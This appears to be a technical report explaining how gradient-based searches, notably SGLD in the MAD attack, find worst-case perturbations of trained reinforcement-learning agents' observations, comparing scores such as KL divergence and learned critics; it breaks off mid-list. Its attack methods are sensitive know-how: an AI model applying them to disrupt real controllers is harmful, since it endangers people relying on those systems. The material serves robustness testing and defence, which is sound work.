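# Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics for finding worst-case observation perturbations against trained agents

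## Trained agents and disturbed observations

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is a search method that follows the gradient of a function and adds random noise to every step. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks learn by trial and error to control robots or play games. Since 2020, researchers in this field have used SGLD to search for small changes to a trained agent's observations that damage its behaviour as much as possible. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) built an attack on trained agents around SGLD in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, and used it to train agents that withstand attacks better. Much of the later work on disturbed observations builds on the paper's formal model.

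### The agent and its environment

At every time step, the simulator of a walking robot sends the robot's controller a list of numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. The list has 11 numbers for Hopper, a one-legged robot, 17 for the two-legged Walker2d and 111 for the four-legged Ant (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*). The true situation in the simulator is the *state*, and the list that reaches the controller is the *observation*. If nothing interferes, the two are the same.

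The controller's *policy* turns an observation into an action, here a set of joint torques. The simulator then computes the next state and a *reward*, a number that for walking robots depends mostly on forward speed. An episode ends when the robot falls or time runs out, and the episode's total reward is the *return*.

The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R$, the probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a *discount factor* $\gamma$, usually just below 1. The discount factor makes distant rewards count for less: at $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of the same reward now. The *value function* of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted return to expect from a given state onward:

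$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

The *action value* $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity for an agent that takes action $a$ first and then follows $\pi$. Theoretical work mostly uses these discounted sums, while experiments usually report the undiscounted return of an episode.

*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) divides training methods into those that learn action values and derive the policy from them, and those that adjust the policy directly. Three training methods are relevant to this report.

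- PPO (proximal policy optimization), as used on the walking robots, trains a network that outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution over continuous actions, and the agent draws its torques from that distribution.
- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) also produces continuous actions, but its network outputs one definite action for each observation.
- DQN (deep Q-network) suits a short menu of discrete actions, such as the joystick moves of an Atari game: the network estimates an action value for each, and the agent takes the highest.

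An attacker who disturbs an observation either changes a DQN agent's action or has no effect at that step, but can shift a robot's torques by any amount.

### An adversary between the world and the agent

A car's satellite positioning can be a few metres off, and a route that would be safe from the reported position may run into a wall from the real one. Zhang and colleagues modelled the worst error of this kind as one chosen by an adversary. Their state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) is an ordinary MDP with an adversary $\nu$ and, for each state $s$, a set $B(s)$ of observations that the adversary may substitute for $s$.

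1. The environment is in state $s$, which the adversary knows.
2. The adversary picks a perturbed observation $\hat{s} = \nu(s)$ from $B(s)$.
3. The agent receives $\hat{s}$ and draws its action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})$.
4. The environment moves to a new state according to $p(\cdot \mid s, a)$ and pays the reward for taking $a$ in $s$.

The last step starts from $s$ and ignores $\hat{s}$. A wrong reading by the controller does not move the robot's leg. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* that any loss therefore comes from the agent choosing a poor action.

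Zhang and colleagues show that this loss can be total, using a toy environment with three states and two actions. The best policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ every state has a value of 100. If the adversary can report any of the three states in place of the true one, it can make the agent take the wrong action every time, and the value of every state drops to 0. A policy that ignores its observation and picks either action with equal probability keeps a value of 50.

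The SA-MDP is easily confused with an older model, the partially observable MDP, in which the agent also receives imperfect observations. One conference reviewer of the 2020 paper found the distinction unclear. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) explains that the observation probabilities in a partially observable MDP are fixed in advance, whereas in an SA-MDP they depend on the adversary's strategy, which the adversary can fit to the agent. The reviewer's confusion has some basis, because an SA-MDP becomes a partially observable MDP when the adversary's strategy is fixed.

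How much power the adversary has depends on $B(s)$. The usual choice, according to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is a ball in the maximum norm:

$$B(s) = \{\hat{s} : \max_i |\hat{s}_i - s_i| \le \epsilon\}$$

Geometrically, this is a box around the true state. All coordinates may move at once, each by up to $\epsilon$ in either direction. The number $\epsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*.

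A single $\epsilon$ for all coordinates suits images, whose pixels share one brightness scale, but is awkward for robots. In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) note that positions, angles and torques can differ greatly in scale, and they give each coordinate its own budget. Zhang and colleagues keep one budget but measure it on normalised states. Normalising usually means subtracting a coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Under that convention, their budget of 0.075 for Hopper allows each reading to be off by up to 7.5% of its standard deviation, or 1.5 degrees if a knee angle has a standard deviation of 20 degrees.

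Their other budgets run from 0.05 for Walker2d to 1.5 for Reacher, a simulated arm, and 1.5 is hard to call a slight change. For Atari games they scale pixels to between 0 and 1 and allow a change of 1/255, one intensity step in an ordinary 8-bit image. A reviewer objected in NeurIPS's published reviews (2020) that the bounds were neither explained nor varied. The paper's appendix does include tests of some settings at several budgets, but the choice of budget is still partly a convention, and results for two attacks can be compared only at the same $\epsilon$ on the same agent.

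The return under the worst perturbations in the box is a lower bound on the agent's return under any errors of that size, natural or malicious. Random noise is much easier to produce, but an agent can pass thousands of random trials without encountering a perturbation in the same box that would severely reduce its return.

Most attacks in this literature are *white-box*, meaning that the attacker has the policy network and all its weights. The attacker can therefore differentiate through the network, computing how its output changes with each coordinate of the observation. The attacker does not need to know how the environment works. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), for example, assumes access to the policy but not to the transition probabilities. White-box access is a strong assumption for an outside intruder, but developers testing their own agent can easily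 meet it.

### Worst at one step, worst over an episode

"Worst case" has two meanings here, and attacks differ in which one they pursue. A one-step attack looks at the current state alone and picks the observation in $B(s)$ that is worst by some score. The score might be the distance between the agent's new action and its normal one, which is the idea behind the SGLD attack. Or it might be an estimated action value, as in the rule that Venkatesh and colleagues use during training:

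$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{\tilde{s} \in B(s)} Q(s, \pi(\tilde{s}))$$

A whole-episode attack chooses all its perturbations together to minimize the agent's expected return. Sun and colleagues call one-step attacks "myopic" and illustrate the difference with an example involving a trap. The myopic adversary only keeps the agent from its best action at each step, while a planning adversary may accept a step that looks harmless because it leads towards the trap. With a walking robot, for example, one perturbation could barely reduce its speed but leave its body leaning, so that a later one makes it fall.

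The two are closer than they look. Zhang and colleagues proved that the value of a fixed policy under the strongest possible adversary, written $\tilde{V}$ here, satisfies

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right]$$

The minimum is over a single perturbation at a single state. The term $\tilde{V}(s')$ accounts for all later steps, because it is the value of the next state when the attack continues optimally. A one-step search would therefore find the worst case for the whole episode if it scored perturbations by the true action value under continued attack. For a deep network in a complicated simulator, that value isn't readily available. One-step attacks use a score that is easier to compute, and how much this weakens them has to be measured experimentally.

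Once the policy is fixed, the agent is part of the adversary's environment, so the adversary faces an MDP of its own. Its states are the true states, its actions are the perturbed observations in $B(s)$, and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Under mild conditions, an MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic, so some optimal adversary always applies the same perturbation in a given state. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) contains a similar proof for adversaries that aim to raise an agent's safety costs. Limiting an attack to one perturbation per state therefore does not lower the maximum damage it can do. SGLD uses random noise to search for that perturbation, but the final choice does not need to be random.

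In small environments, the adversary's problem can be solved exactly. Zhang and colleagues (2021) let an adversary shift the position reported to an agent on a grid by one cell in any of four directions. The agent reached its target easily without interference, but the optimal adversary repeatedly sent it into a trap. The agent used exact tables rather than a neural network, so the weakness lay in the policy itself. More generally, an attacker who fully knows the environment and the policy can compute the best attack in polynomial time with standard planning methods, according to *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

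Finding the worst perturbations is harder in Hopper because its states are continuous, each of the adversary's "actions" is a point in an 11-dimensional box, and the transition probabilities are built into a physics simulator. One option is to train the adversary by reinforcement learning. Another is a one-step gradient search, which takes less computation.

All of this depends on the policy staying fixed. If the agent can also adapt, there may be no memoryless policy that is best in every state, and Kaplowitz and colleagues proved in 2026 that letting the agent remember past observations does not solve this problem. Testing an agent after training avoids it because the agent's weights no longer change.

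### Searching with gradients

Suppose the attacker has chosen a score $f(\hat{s})$ to maximize. The attacker cannot try every candidate. Checking every corner of the box around a state is feasible for Hopper, where the box has 2,048 corners, but not for Humanoid, which Zhang and colleagues also attack and whose 376 coordinates give about $10^{113}$ corners. For a neural network, the worst point also may not be at a corner.

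*Gradient ascent* starts from some point and repeatedly moves a little way in the direction in which $f$ rises fastest. Nothing in this rule keeps the point inside the budget, so *projected gradient descent* (PGD), which keeps that name even when the search goes uphill, adds a correction after each step:

$$\hat{s}^{k+1} = \text{proj}_{B(s)}\left(\hat{s}^k + \eta \nabla f(\hat{s}^k)\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. If a coordinate has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its true value, projecting onto the box moves it back to the limit.

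The method with which the study of such attacks began is cruder still. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step and treats the network as if it were linear. For a linear function $w^\top x$, the best perturbation within the box moves every coordinate by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight, which raises the output by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. FGSM uses the gradient at the true observation in place of $w$:

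$$\hat{s} = s + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla f(s))$$

The linear case also explains why random noise is a weak test. If $n$ weights have equal magnitude, the effects of moving each coordinate by $\epsilon$ with a random sign mostly cancel out, and the total effect is typically $\sqrt{n}$ times smaller than that of the aligned perturbation. For an image of 42 by 42 pixels, the factor is 42. Kos and Song used images of that size from the Atari game Pong in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) and found FGSM orders of magnitude more effective than random noise.

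Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, ran the first tests of this sort on trained agents. The agents played four Atari games and were trained with DQN, or with TRPO or A3C, which adjust the policy directly. The score was the cross-entropy loss used for image classifiers, with the agent's preferred action as the correct label, so raising the loss pushed the agent away from that action. A DQN agent's choice jumps from one action to another, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. They therefore first converted the DQN agents' action values into smooth probabilities.

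In many cases, a perturbation budget of 0.001, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, cut the return by half or more. This budget is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image, so converting the observations to 8 bits would erase the perturbation. The attack also worked, though less well, with gradients from a different agent trained on the same game, so hiding the weights is only a partial defence.

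PGD with several steps is the stronger attack because it recomputes the gradient at each step. Against DQN agents, Zhang and colleagues used a version that takes $K$ steps, each moving every coordinate by $\epsilon/K$ in the direction of its gradient's sign, so the total change to a coordinate never exceeds $\epsilon$. With ten steps per frame and $\epsilon = 1/255$, the attack lowered an ordinary Pong agent's game score from a perfect 21 to −21, the lowest possible. The attack's score $f$ was again the cross-entropy against the agent's preferred action. Computing that loss requires a finite set of actions, which a walking robot's controller does not have, so an attack on it needs a different score.

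## What the search tries to maximise

For agents with continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues propose two kinds of score. The first measures how much the agent's action differs from its normal one, and their maximal action difference (MAD) attack uses SGLD to maximise it. The second increases as the estimated reward from the action falls. The choice matters because a search can maximise its score and still do little harm.

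### The size of a change in action

Let $\mu(s)$ be the mean action that a PPO agent's network computes for the observation $s$, and let the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describe how widely the agent's torques scatter around that mean. To measure how much a perturbed observation $\hat{s}$ changes the agent's behaviour, the attacker has to compare two distributions. MAD does this with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

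$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\right]$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are the same, and it grows as actions that are common under $p$ become rare under $q$. For two Gaussians over $n$ torques, whose means differ by $\delta = \mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)$, it has a closed form:

$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\delta^\top \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1} \delta + \text{tr}(\Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}\Sigma_s) - n + \log\frac{|\Sigma_{\hat{s}}|}{|\Sigma_s|}\right]$$

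Zhang and colleagues assume that $\Sigma$ is the same for every observation. The logarithm is then $\log 1 = 0$. The trace is that of the identity matrix, which equals $n$ and cancels the $-n$. Only the part with the means remains, and the factor of one half does not affect where the maximum lies. The attacker therefore looks for

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \; (\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s))^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s))$$

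Their $\Sigma$ is also diagonal, so the score is the sum, over the torques, of each squared change divided by that torque's variance. A shift of 0.1 adds 1 to the score if the torque's standard deviation is 0.1, but only 0.04 if it is 0.5. This weighting may partly reflect damage, if training narrows the scatter of the joints where errors do the most damage. But a fixed $\Sigma$ gives each torque the same weight when a foot is pushing off as when the robot is in mid-air.

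A DDPG agent outputs a single deterministic action, and the KL divergence between two different deterministic actions is infinite. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculate the score as if every coordinate of the action had equal Gaussian noise, which does not have to be added to the agent itself. The covariance is then a multiple of the identity matrix $I$, and they set $\Sigma = I$ because a common factor does not change where the maximum is. The score becomes the squared distance between the two actions, $\|\pi(\hat{s}) - \pi(s)\|^2$.

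Both versions are zero at the true observation, and so is their gradient, which is why the search needs noise or a random start.

### From changed actions to lost reward

Zhang and colleagues link changed actions to lost reward with a theorem about the *total variation distance*. For discrete actions, this is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities:

$$D_{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

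It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never produce the same action. With $V_\pi$ for the agent's ordinary value and $\tilde{V}$ for its value under the strongest adversary, the theorem is

$$\max_s \left[V_\pi(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\right] \le \alpha \, \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |R|$$

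The proof uses a result from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) that bounds the difference in value between any two policies. The result applies because, when an adversary disturbs an agent's observations, the agent behaves exactly like an undisturbed agent with a different policy. The loss in value comes both from the different actions the agent takes in states it would have visited anyway and from the different states those actions lead to.

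In September 2026, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reported that the constant is wrong. The first part of the loss builds up over the whole episode, so it needs a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ that the 2020 proof left out. With that factor restored, the constant simplifies:

$$2\max|R|\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] = \frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

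At $\gamma = 0.99$, the correction raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward, a change of 1%. At $\gamma = 0.5$, it would raise the constant from 6 to 8. Andam and colleagues call the error minor. They also replace the maximum over states with an average over the states that the undisturbed agent visits, which is closer to what robust training methods compute.

With either constant, the bound is too loose to predict what will happen to a trained robot. Rewards are at most $\max|R|$ in size, so a discounted return at $\gamma = 0.99$ lies between $-100\max|R|$ and $100\max|R|$, and two returns can differ by at most $200\max|R|$. The bound allows a loss of $20{,}000\max|R|$ times the total variation distance, so it improves on that limit only when the distance is below 0.01, or $1-\gamma$ in general.

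That threshold leaves very little room. For two Gaussians with the same covariance,

$$D_{TV} = 2\Phi(m/2) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and $m$ is the square root of the MAD score. The distance reaches 0.01 at $m \approx 0.025$. For an agent with a single torque, the guarantee is empty once an adversary can move the mean by 2.5% of its standard deviation. The formula does have one reassuring consequence for MAD. The total variation distance rises with $m$, as does the KL divergence, so for these agents the perturbation that maximizes one also maximizes the other.

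Better algebra would not tighten the corrected bound much. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step until its first wrong action, then −1 at that step and every later one, whatever it does next. If an adversary can raise the probability of the wrong action from 0 to 0.001, the agent's value falls by 18.2 at $\gamma = 0.99$, close to the corrected bound of 20. A constant that holds for every environment has to allow for such irreversible mistakes. A robot that can recover from a bad step will usually lose far less.

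For an attacker, the direction of the inequality is a bigger problem than its size. If no perturbation changes the action distribution much, the agent cannot lose much reward, so someone training a robust agent can penalise large changes. But a perturbation that changes the action a great deal may not reduce the agent's reward at all.

### Lowering an estimated value

An attacker can use action values to target the agent's return directly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017) defines an attack as a perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the worst action, the one with the lowest $Q$ value. The paper contrasts this with the earlier attack by Huang and colleagues, which makes the best action less likely. Under that earlier attack, the agent may take the second-best action instead and lose almost no return.

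Their experiments suggest that the score can matter more than the search method. They attacked agents on two small tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving an underpowered car up a hill. Drawing several random perturbations and keeping the one whose action had the lowest $Q$ value did more damage than the gradient attack of Huang and colleagues. Combining the new score with gradients did even more damage. These tasks are easy for random sampling because their observations have only four and two coordinates, respectively.

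For DDPG agents, the attacker can take $Q$ from the critic, a network that DDPG trains alongside the policy to estimate action values. This gives the *critic attack*. The original version follows the gradient of $Q(s, \pi(s))$ with respect to the observation:

$$\frac{d}{ds}\,Q(s, \pi(s)) = \nabla_s Q(s, a) + J_\pi(s)^\top \, \nabla_a Q(s, a)$$

Here $a = \pi(s)$, and the matrix $J_\pi(s)$ holds the derivatives of the action with respect to the observation. The first term describes how the value would change if the robot were actually in a different state, and the second describes how the observation affects the value through the action. The perturbation does not change the true state, so the first term should not be there. A search that includes it may drift towards observations of a robot about to fall. These observations have a low value because falling is bad, but the action they trigger,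 perhaps a recovery step, may do no harm to an upright robot.

Pattanaik and colleagues partly made up for this. They tried several random step lengths along the gradient and kept the candidate whose action had the lowest value at the true state. The final choice therefore used the right score, but all the candidates lay along a direction that came from the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues fixed the value at the true state throughout:

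$$\hat{s}^{k+1} = \hat{s}^k - \eta \, \text{proj}\left[\nabla_{\hat{s}^k} Q(s, \pi(\hat{s}^k))\right]$$

Here the projection acts on the step to keep the search within the perturbation budget. The corrected attack was found to be more successful. If $Q$ were the exact action value, the perturbation that minimises this score would trigger the worst reachable action at $s$.

A PPO agent has no such $Q$, because its critic estimates only $V(s)$, the value of being in a state. As a baseline for PPO, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker search for the observation with the lowest $V(\hat{s})$. They explain that this is the wrong target, because $V(\hat{s})$ is the value of being in $\hat{s}$, whereas the attacker needs the value of taking the action $\pi(\hat{s})$ in $s$. An agent that observes a low-value state may just act more cautiously. In one of their tests, a Humanoid agent earned slightly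 more on average under this attack than without it (5,495 against 5,271), although the difference is well within the spread between episodes.

Even where a $Q$ network exists, using it to judge an agent's robustness is problematic. The network is left over from training, and the agent does not use it to choose actions. If the network is inaccurate or its gradients are erratic, the attack will fail and the agent will look more robust than it is.

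### Learning a better critic

The *robust Sarsa* (RS) attack replaces the leftover critic with a new one. Once training is over, the policy is fixed, so an attacker can run the agent, record what happens and fit a network $Q$ to its action values. The method is a form of Sarsa, a standard algorithm that takes its name from the five quantities it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Zhang and colleagues minimize

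$$\sum_i \left[r_i + \gamma Q(s_i', a_i') - Q(s_i, a_i)\right]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat{a} \in B(a_i)} \left[Q(s_i, \hat{a}) - Q(s_i, a_i)\right]^2$$

The first sum is the *temporal-difference* loss, which penalises any difference between the value of an action and the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the next action. The second sum penalises a network whose estimate changes sharply when the action changes slightly. $B(a_i)$ is a small box around the recorded action, for example 0.05 in each direction when actions run from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The box starts at zero size and grows during training. Zhang and colleagues replace the maximum inside the second sum with a guaranteed upper bound, computed by convex relaxation, and minimise that bound.

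The penalty is included because the attack follows the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action. A network can predict values well for the actions it has seen and still have false dips nearby, and a gradient search would move towards them. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack with a critic smoothed by the penalty and with an unsmoothed one. An ordinary PPO agent on Hopper kept an average return of 2,757 when attacked with the unsmoothed critic, and 779 with the smoothed one. A DDPG agent balancing a pole kept its full 1,000 points under the unsmoothed critic but only 92 under the smoothed one. The penalty does not always help. Against the ordinary Humanoid agent, the attack was stronger with the unsmoothed critic, which left a return of 716, compared with 1,036 for the smoothed one.

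MAD requires only the policy network and a single observation, while RS also requires episodes in the environment, their rewards and a separate training run. The RS critic learns from episodes without attacks, so it estimates the return as if observations were unperturbed from the next step onward. This estimate is only approximate when the attack continues.

The two scores can be combined. The hybrid RS+MAD attack minimizes

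$$L(\hat{s}) = w \, Q_{RS}(s, \pi(\hat{s})) - (1 - w)\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

so it favours actions that are both unusual and low in estimated value. Zhang and colleagues recommend a weight $w$ that roughly balances the two terms. They add that $w$ is typically close to 1, because action values can be much larger than KL divergences. With the formula as they print it, that seems backwards. If the action value is around 300 and the divergence around 1, balance requires a $w$ of about 0.003, and a weight near 1 would make the attack almost pure RS. In practice they try several weights and report the lowest return.

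### Why a large change can be harmless

RS often does better than MAD because MAD is myopic, according to the MAD paper's reply to the conference's reviewers. MAD maximizes the difference at one step without trying to reduce the total reward.

MAD can miss the most harmful action, as a driving example shows. A car approaches an obstacle in the middle of the road, and its controller steers 10 degrees left to pass it. Suppose the budget allows the attacker to produce any steering angle from 10 degrees left to 10 degrees right. MAD selects 10 degrees right, the largest possible change, and the car passes safely on the other side. An attacker with an accurate action value would make the car go straight ahead, which is half the change but causes a crash.

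Other researchers have kept the idea of comparing action distributions but changed the measure. DAPGD, an attack by Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, uses the *Bhattacharyya distance*, which depends on how much two distributions overlap:

$$D_B(p, q) = -\ln \int \sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)} \; da$$

Duan and colleagues criticise attacks that draw a single action from the policy and compute the gradient for that action alone. They argue that such a gradient reflects only a local weakness, while a distance between whole distributions also takes neighbouring actions into account. MAD already compares whole distributions, so this argument does not distinguish their objective from MAD's. For Gaussians with equal covariance, the Bhattacharyya distance is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence, so the same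 perturbation maximises both.

The MAD and DAPGD scores do differ when the network also outputs the standard deviation of the actions. Suppose a perturbation leaves the mean torque alone but shrinks its standard deviation from 1 to 0.1. The agent behaves much as before, only more consistently. The KL divergence is 47, as large as if the mean had moved by almost ten standard deviations, so this perturbation would score very highly in a MAD search. The Bhattacharyya distance is 0.81, equivalent to a shift of about two and a half standard deviations. DAPGD is therefore less sensitive to changes in standard deviation, but it is just as myopic as MAD because neither score includes an estimate of reward.

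A comparison in *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this matters in practice. They attacked DreamerV3, an agent that receives images and keeps a running memory of what it has seen, on a simulated walker task and Pong. MAD also works for Pong's discrete actions, because the KL divergence is then a sum over the possible moves. The budget was 24/255 per pixel, 24 times what Zhang and colleagues used for Atari games. The comparison includes PA-AD, the attack by Sun and colleagues in which a trained adversary chooses how to push the agent's actions, and CIVA, the paper's new attack.

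| Attack | Walker: KL divergence of actions | Walker: return lost | Pong: KL divergence of actions | Pong: return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.753 | 1.8% | 0.155 | 66.7% |
| DAPGD | 0.775 | 18.8% | 0.080 | 9.5% |
| PA-AD | 1.35 | 17.4% | 0.069 | 19.0% |
| CIVA | 1.130 | 26.1% | 0.184 | 85.7% |

On the walker, MAD and DAPGD changed the agent's actions by almost the same amount, yet DAPGD reduced its return by ten times as much. On Pong, MAD did far more damage than DAPGD. Each figure is an average over only five episodes, so small differences mean little, but these gaps are large. Wang and colleagues conclude that KL divergence alone is not enough to judge an attack.

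Wang and colleagues' tests of CIVA's components isolate the effect of the score better. CIVA first computes perturbations that lower the critic's predicted value on 600 frames, then extracts the 32 main directions among them and searches only along those. When they replaced predicted value with predicted immediate reward and kept the rest of the method, the KL divergence on the walker fell only slightly, from 1.130 to 1.054, but the loss of return fell from 26.1% to 4.8%. The agent still acted very differently, but in ways that barely affected its long-term reward.

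CIVA scores a perturbed observation by its predicted value, the same kind of score that works poorly against PPO. It may work better against DreamerV3 because a false image enters the agent's memory and can affect its actions for many steps.

The walker results also suggest that MAD's score may not fully explain its poor performance. MAD is designed to maximise KL divergence, yet it produced the smallest divergence of the six attacks that Wang and colleagues compared. Each attack had only a few gradient steps per frame, and at least on this agent, the MAD search seems to have stopped well short of its maximum.

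## Why plain gradient ascent stalls at the true observation

The obvious place to start a MAD search is the true observation, but plain gradient ascent can never leave it.

Write $f(\hat{s})$ for the MAD score and $J(\hat{s})$ for the Jacobian of $\mu$, the matrix of its derivatives. The gradient of the score is

$$\nabla f(\hat{s}) = 2\,J(\hat{s})^\top \Sigma^{-1}\left(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\right)$$

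At $\hat{s} = s$ the difference in brackets is zero, so the gradient is zero however sensitive the network is to its input. Gradient ascent that starts there never changes the observation, no matter how many steps it takes. Sign steps also fail, because the sign of zero is zero.

Plain gradient ascent stalls at the true observation with any smooth distance between action distributions. The distance is never negative and is zero when the two distributions are equal, so the true observation is a minimum, where the gradient is zero. This applies to the KL divergence between discrete action distributions and the Bhattacharyya distance in DAPGD. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the penalty they use to train robust PPO agents, which has the same form as the MAD score.

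Taking the square root of the score removes the flatness at the true observation, but plain gradient ascent still stalls there. Near that point, the root grows in proportion to the size of the perturbation, so its graph looks like a cone standing on its tip. The graph rises in every direction from the tip, so it has no gradient there. The penalty for DDPG agents has this shape because it uses the unsquared distance between two actions. At the true observation, automatic differentiation returns either zero or an invalid number for the penalty's gradient, depending on the implementation.

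### Why attacks on DQN agents can start there

The PGD attack on DQN agents does start at the true observation, without noise, and it works. With $p_a$ for the softmax probabilities computed from the action values, and a label $y$ that is 1 for the agent's preferred action and 0 for every other, the gradient of the cross-entropy score is

$$\nabla f(\hat{s}) = \sum_a \left(p_a(\hat{s}) - y_a\right) \nabla Q(\hat{s}, a)$$

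Suppose a game has two moves, and the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The brackets are then −0.3 for the preferred move and +0.3 for the other, so the first step lowers the preferred move's value relative to the other's. If the label were the agent's own probabilities at the true observation, both brackets would be zero and the search would stall just as MAD does. The search avoids this because the label gives the preferred move a probability of exactly 1, which a softmax never reaches.

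It can come very close, though. If the preferred action's value exceeds the other's by 20, the brackets shrink to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. Sign steps don't depend on the gradient's length, so the attack still moves, but rounding errors can corrupt the direction.

The corrected critic attack follows $J^\top \nabla_a Q$, which is usually not zero. But DDPG trains its policy to choose the action with the highest $Q$, and $\nabla_a Q$ is zero at a maximum inside the allowed range of actions. The critic attack would therefore also stall against a perfectly trained DDPG agent at such a maximum. It works in practice because training does not bring $\nabla_a Q$ all the way to zero.

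### The curvature at the true observation

With no slope at the true observation, the local information about which way to go is in the second derivatives. Differentiating the gradient of the MAD score gives two terms. One contains the derivative of $J$ multiplied by $\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)$, and it vanishes at $\hat{s} = s$. The other gives the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives:

$$\nabla^2 f(s) = 2\,J^\top \Sigma^{-1} J$$

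For a small perturbation $\delta$, the score is therefore approximately

$$f(s + \delta) \approx \delta^\top J^\top \Sigma^{-1} J\, \delta$$

Among small perturbations of a given Euclidean length, the best one points along the eigenvector of this matrix with the largest eigenvalue. Hopper has 11 observation coordinates but only three torques, so the matrix has at most three non-zero eigenvalues. In at least eight independent directions, a small change to the observation has no effect at this order and leaves the action almost unchanged.

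The top eigenvector is not always the best direction when the budget is a box. Suppose two coordinates each control a separate torque, with slopes of 1 and 0.5 and unit variances. The top eigenvector involves only the first coordinate, and moving that coordinate by $\epsilon$ scores $\epsilon^2$. A box lets the attacker move both coordinates by $\epsilon$, which scores $1.25\epsilon^2$.

The small number of torques also narrows the search here. A best corner for the quadratic approximation must have the same signs as $J^\top v$ for some vector $v$ with one entry per torque. In Hopper, that leaves at most 112 of the 2,048 corners, few enough to check one by one. Because the quadratic is an approximation, the corner this finds may not be the best one for the actual objective.

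The approximation also gives $\delta$ and $-\delta$ the same score, so the Hessian can identify the line along which the agent is most sensitive but not which direction along it is worse.

### An example with two peaks

A policy with one observation coordinate $x$ and one torque shows why the choice of side matters. Let the mean torque be

$$a(x) = x + 4x^2$$

with a true observation of 0, a budget of 0.1 and a variance of 1. The MAD score is

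$$f(x) = (x + 4x^2)^2 = x^2 + 8x^3 + 16x^4$$

The score is zero at the true observation and rises in both directions up to the limits of the budget. At $x = 0.1$ the torque is 0.14 and the score is 0.0196. At $x = -0.1$ the torque is −0.06 and the score is 0.0036. Both points are local maxima within the budget, but the score at the first is more than five times as high.

A noiseless search that starts slightly to the right of 0 climbs to the better maximum, and one that starts slightly to the left climbs to the worse one, at −0.1. From there, every small permitted move lowers the score. To reach the better maximum in small steps, the search would have to go back through 0, where the score is lowest.

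The Hessian at 0 is 2, so the quadratic approximation is $x^2$, which predicts a score of 0.01 at both ends. This prediction is too low by about half on the right and almost three times too high on the left. With a budget of 0.01, the error would be about 8% on either side. Attackers can therefore trust the curvature for very small perturbations, but a larger budget may include peaks that can't be predicted from the curvature at 0.

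### Ways to get moving

Researchers working on image classifiers met the same flat point before the MAD attack existed. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, train a classifier so that its output probabilities change as little as possible under the worst small perturbation of an image. The method needs no correct labels, so it can also learn from unlabelled images. To find the perturbation, they estimate the top eigenvector by *power iteration*:

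1. Draw a random direction $d$ of length 1.
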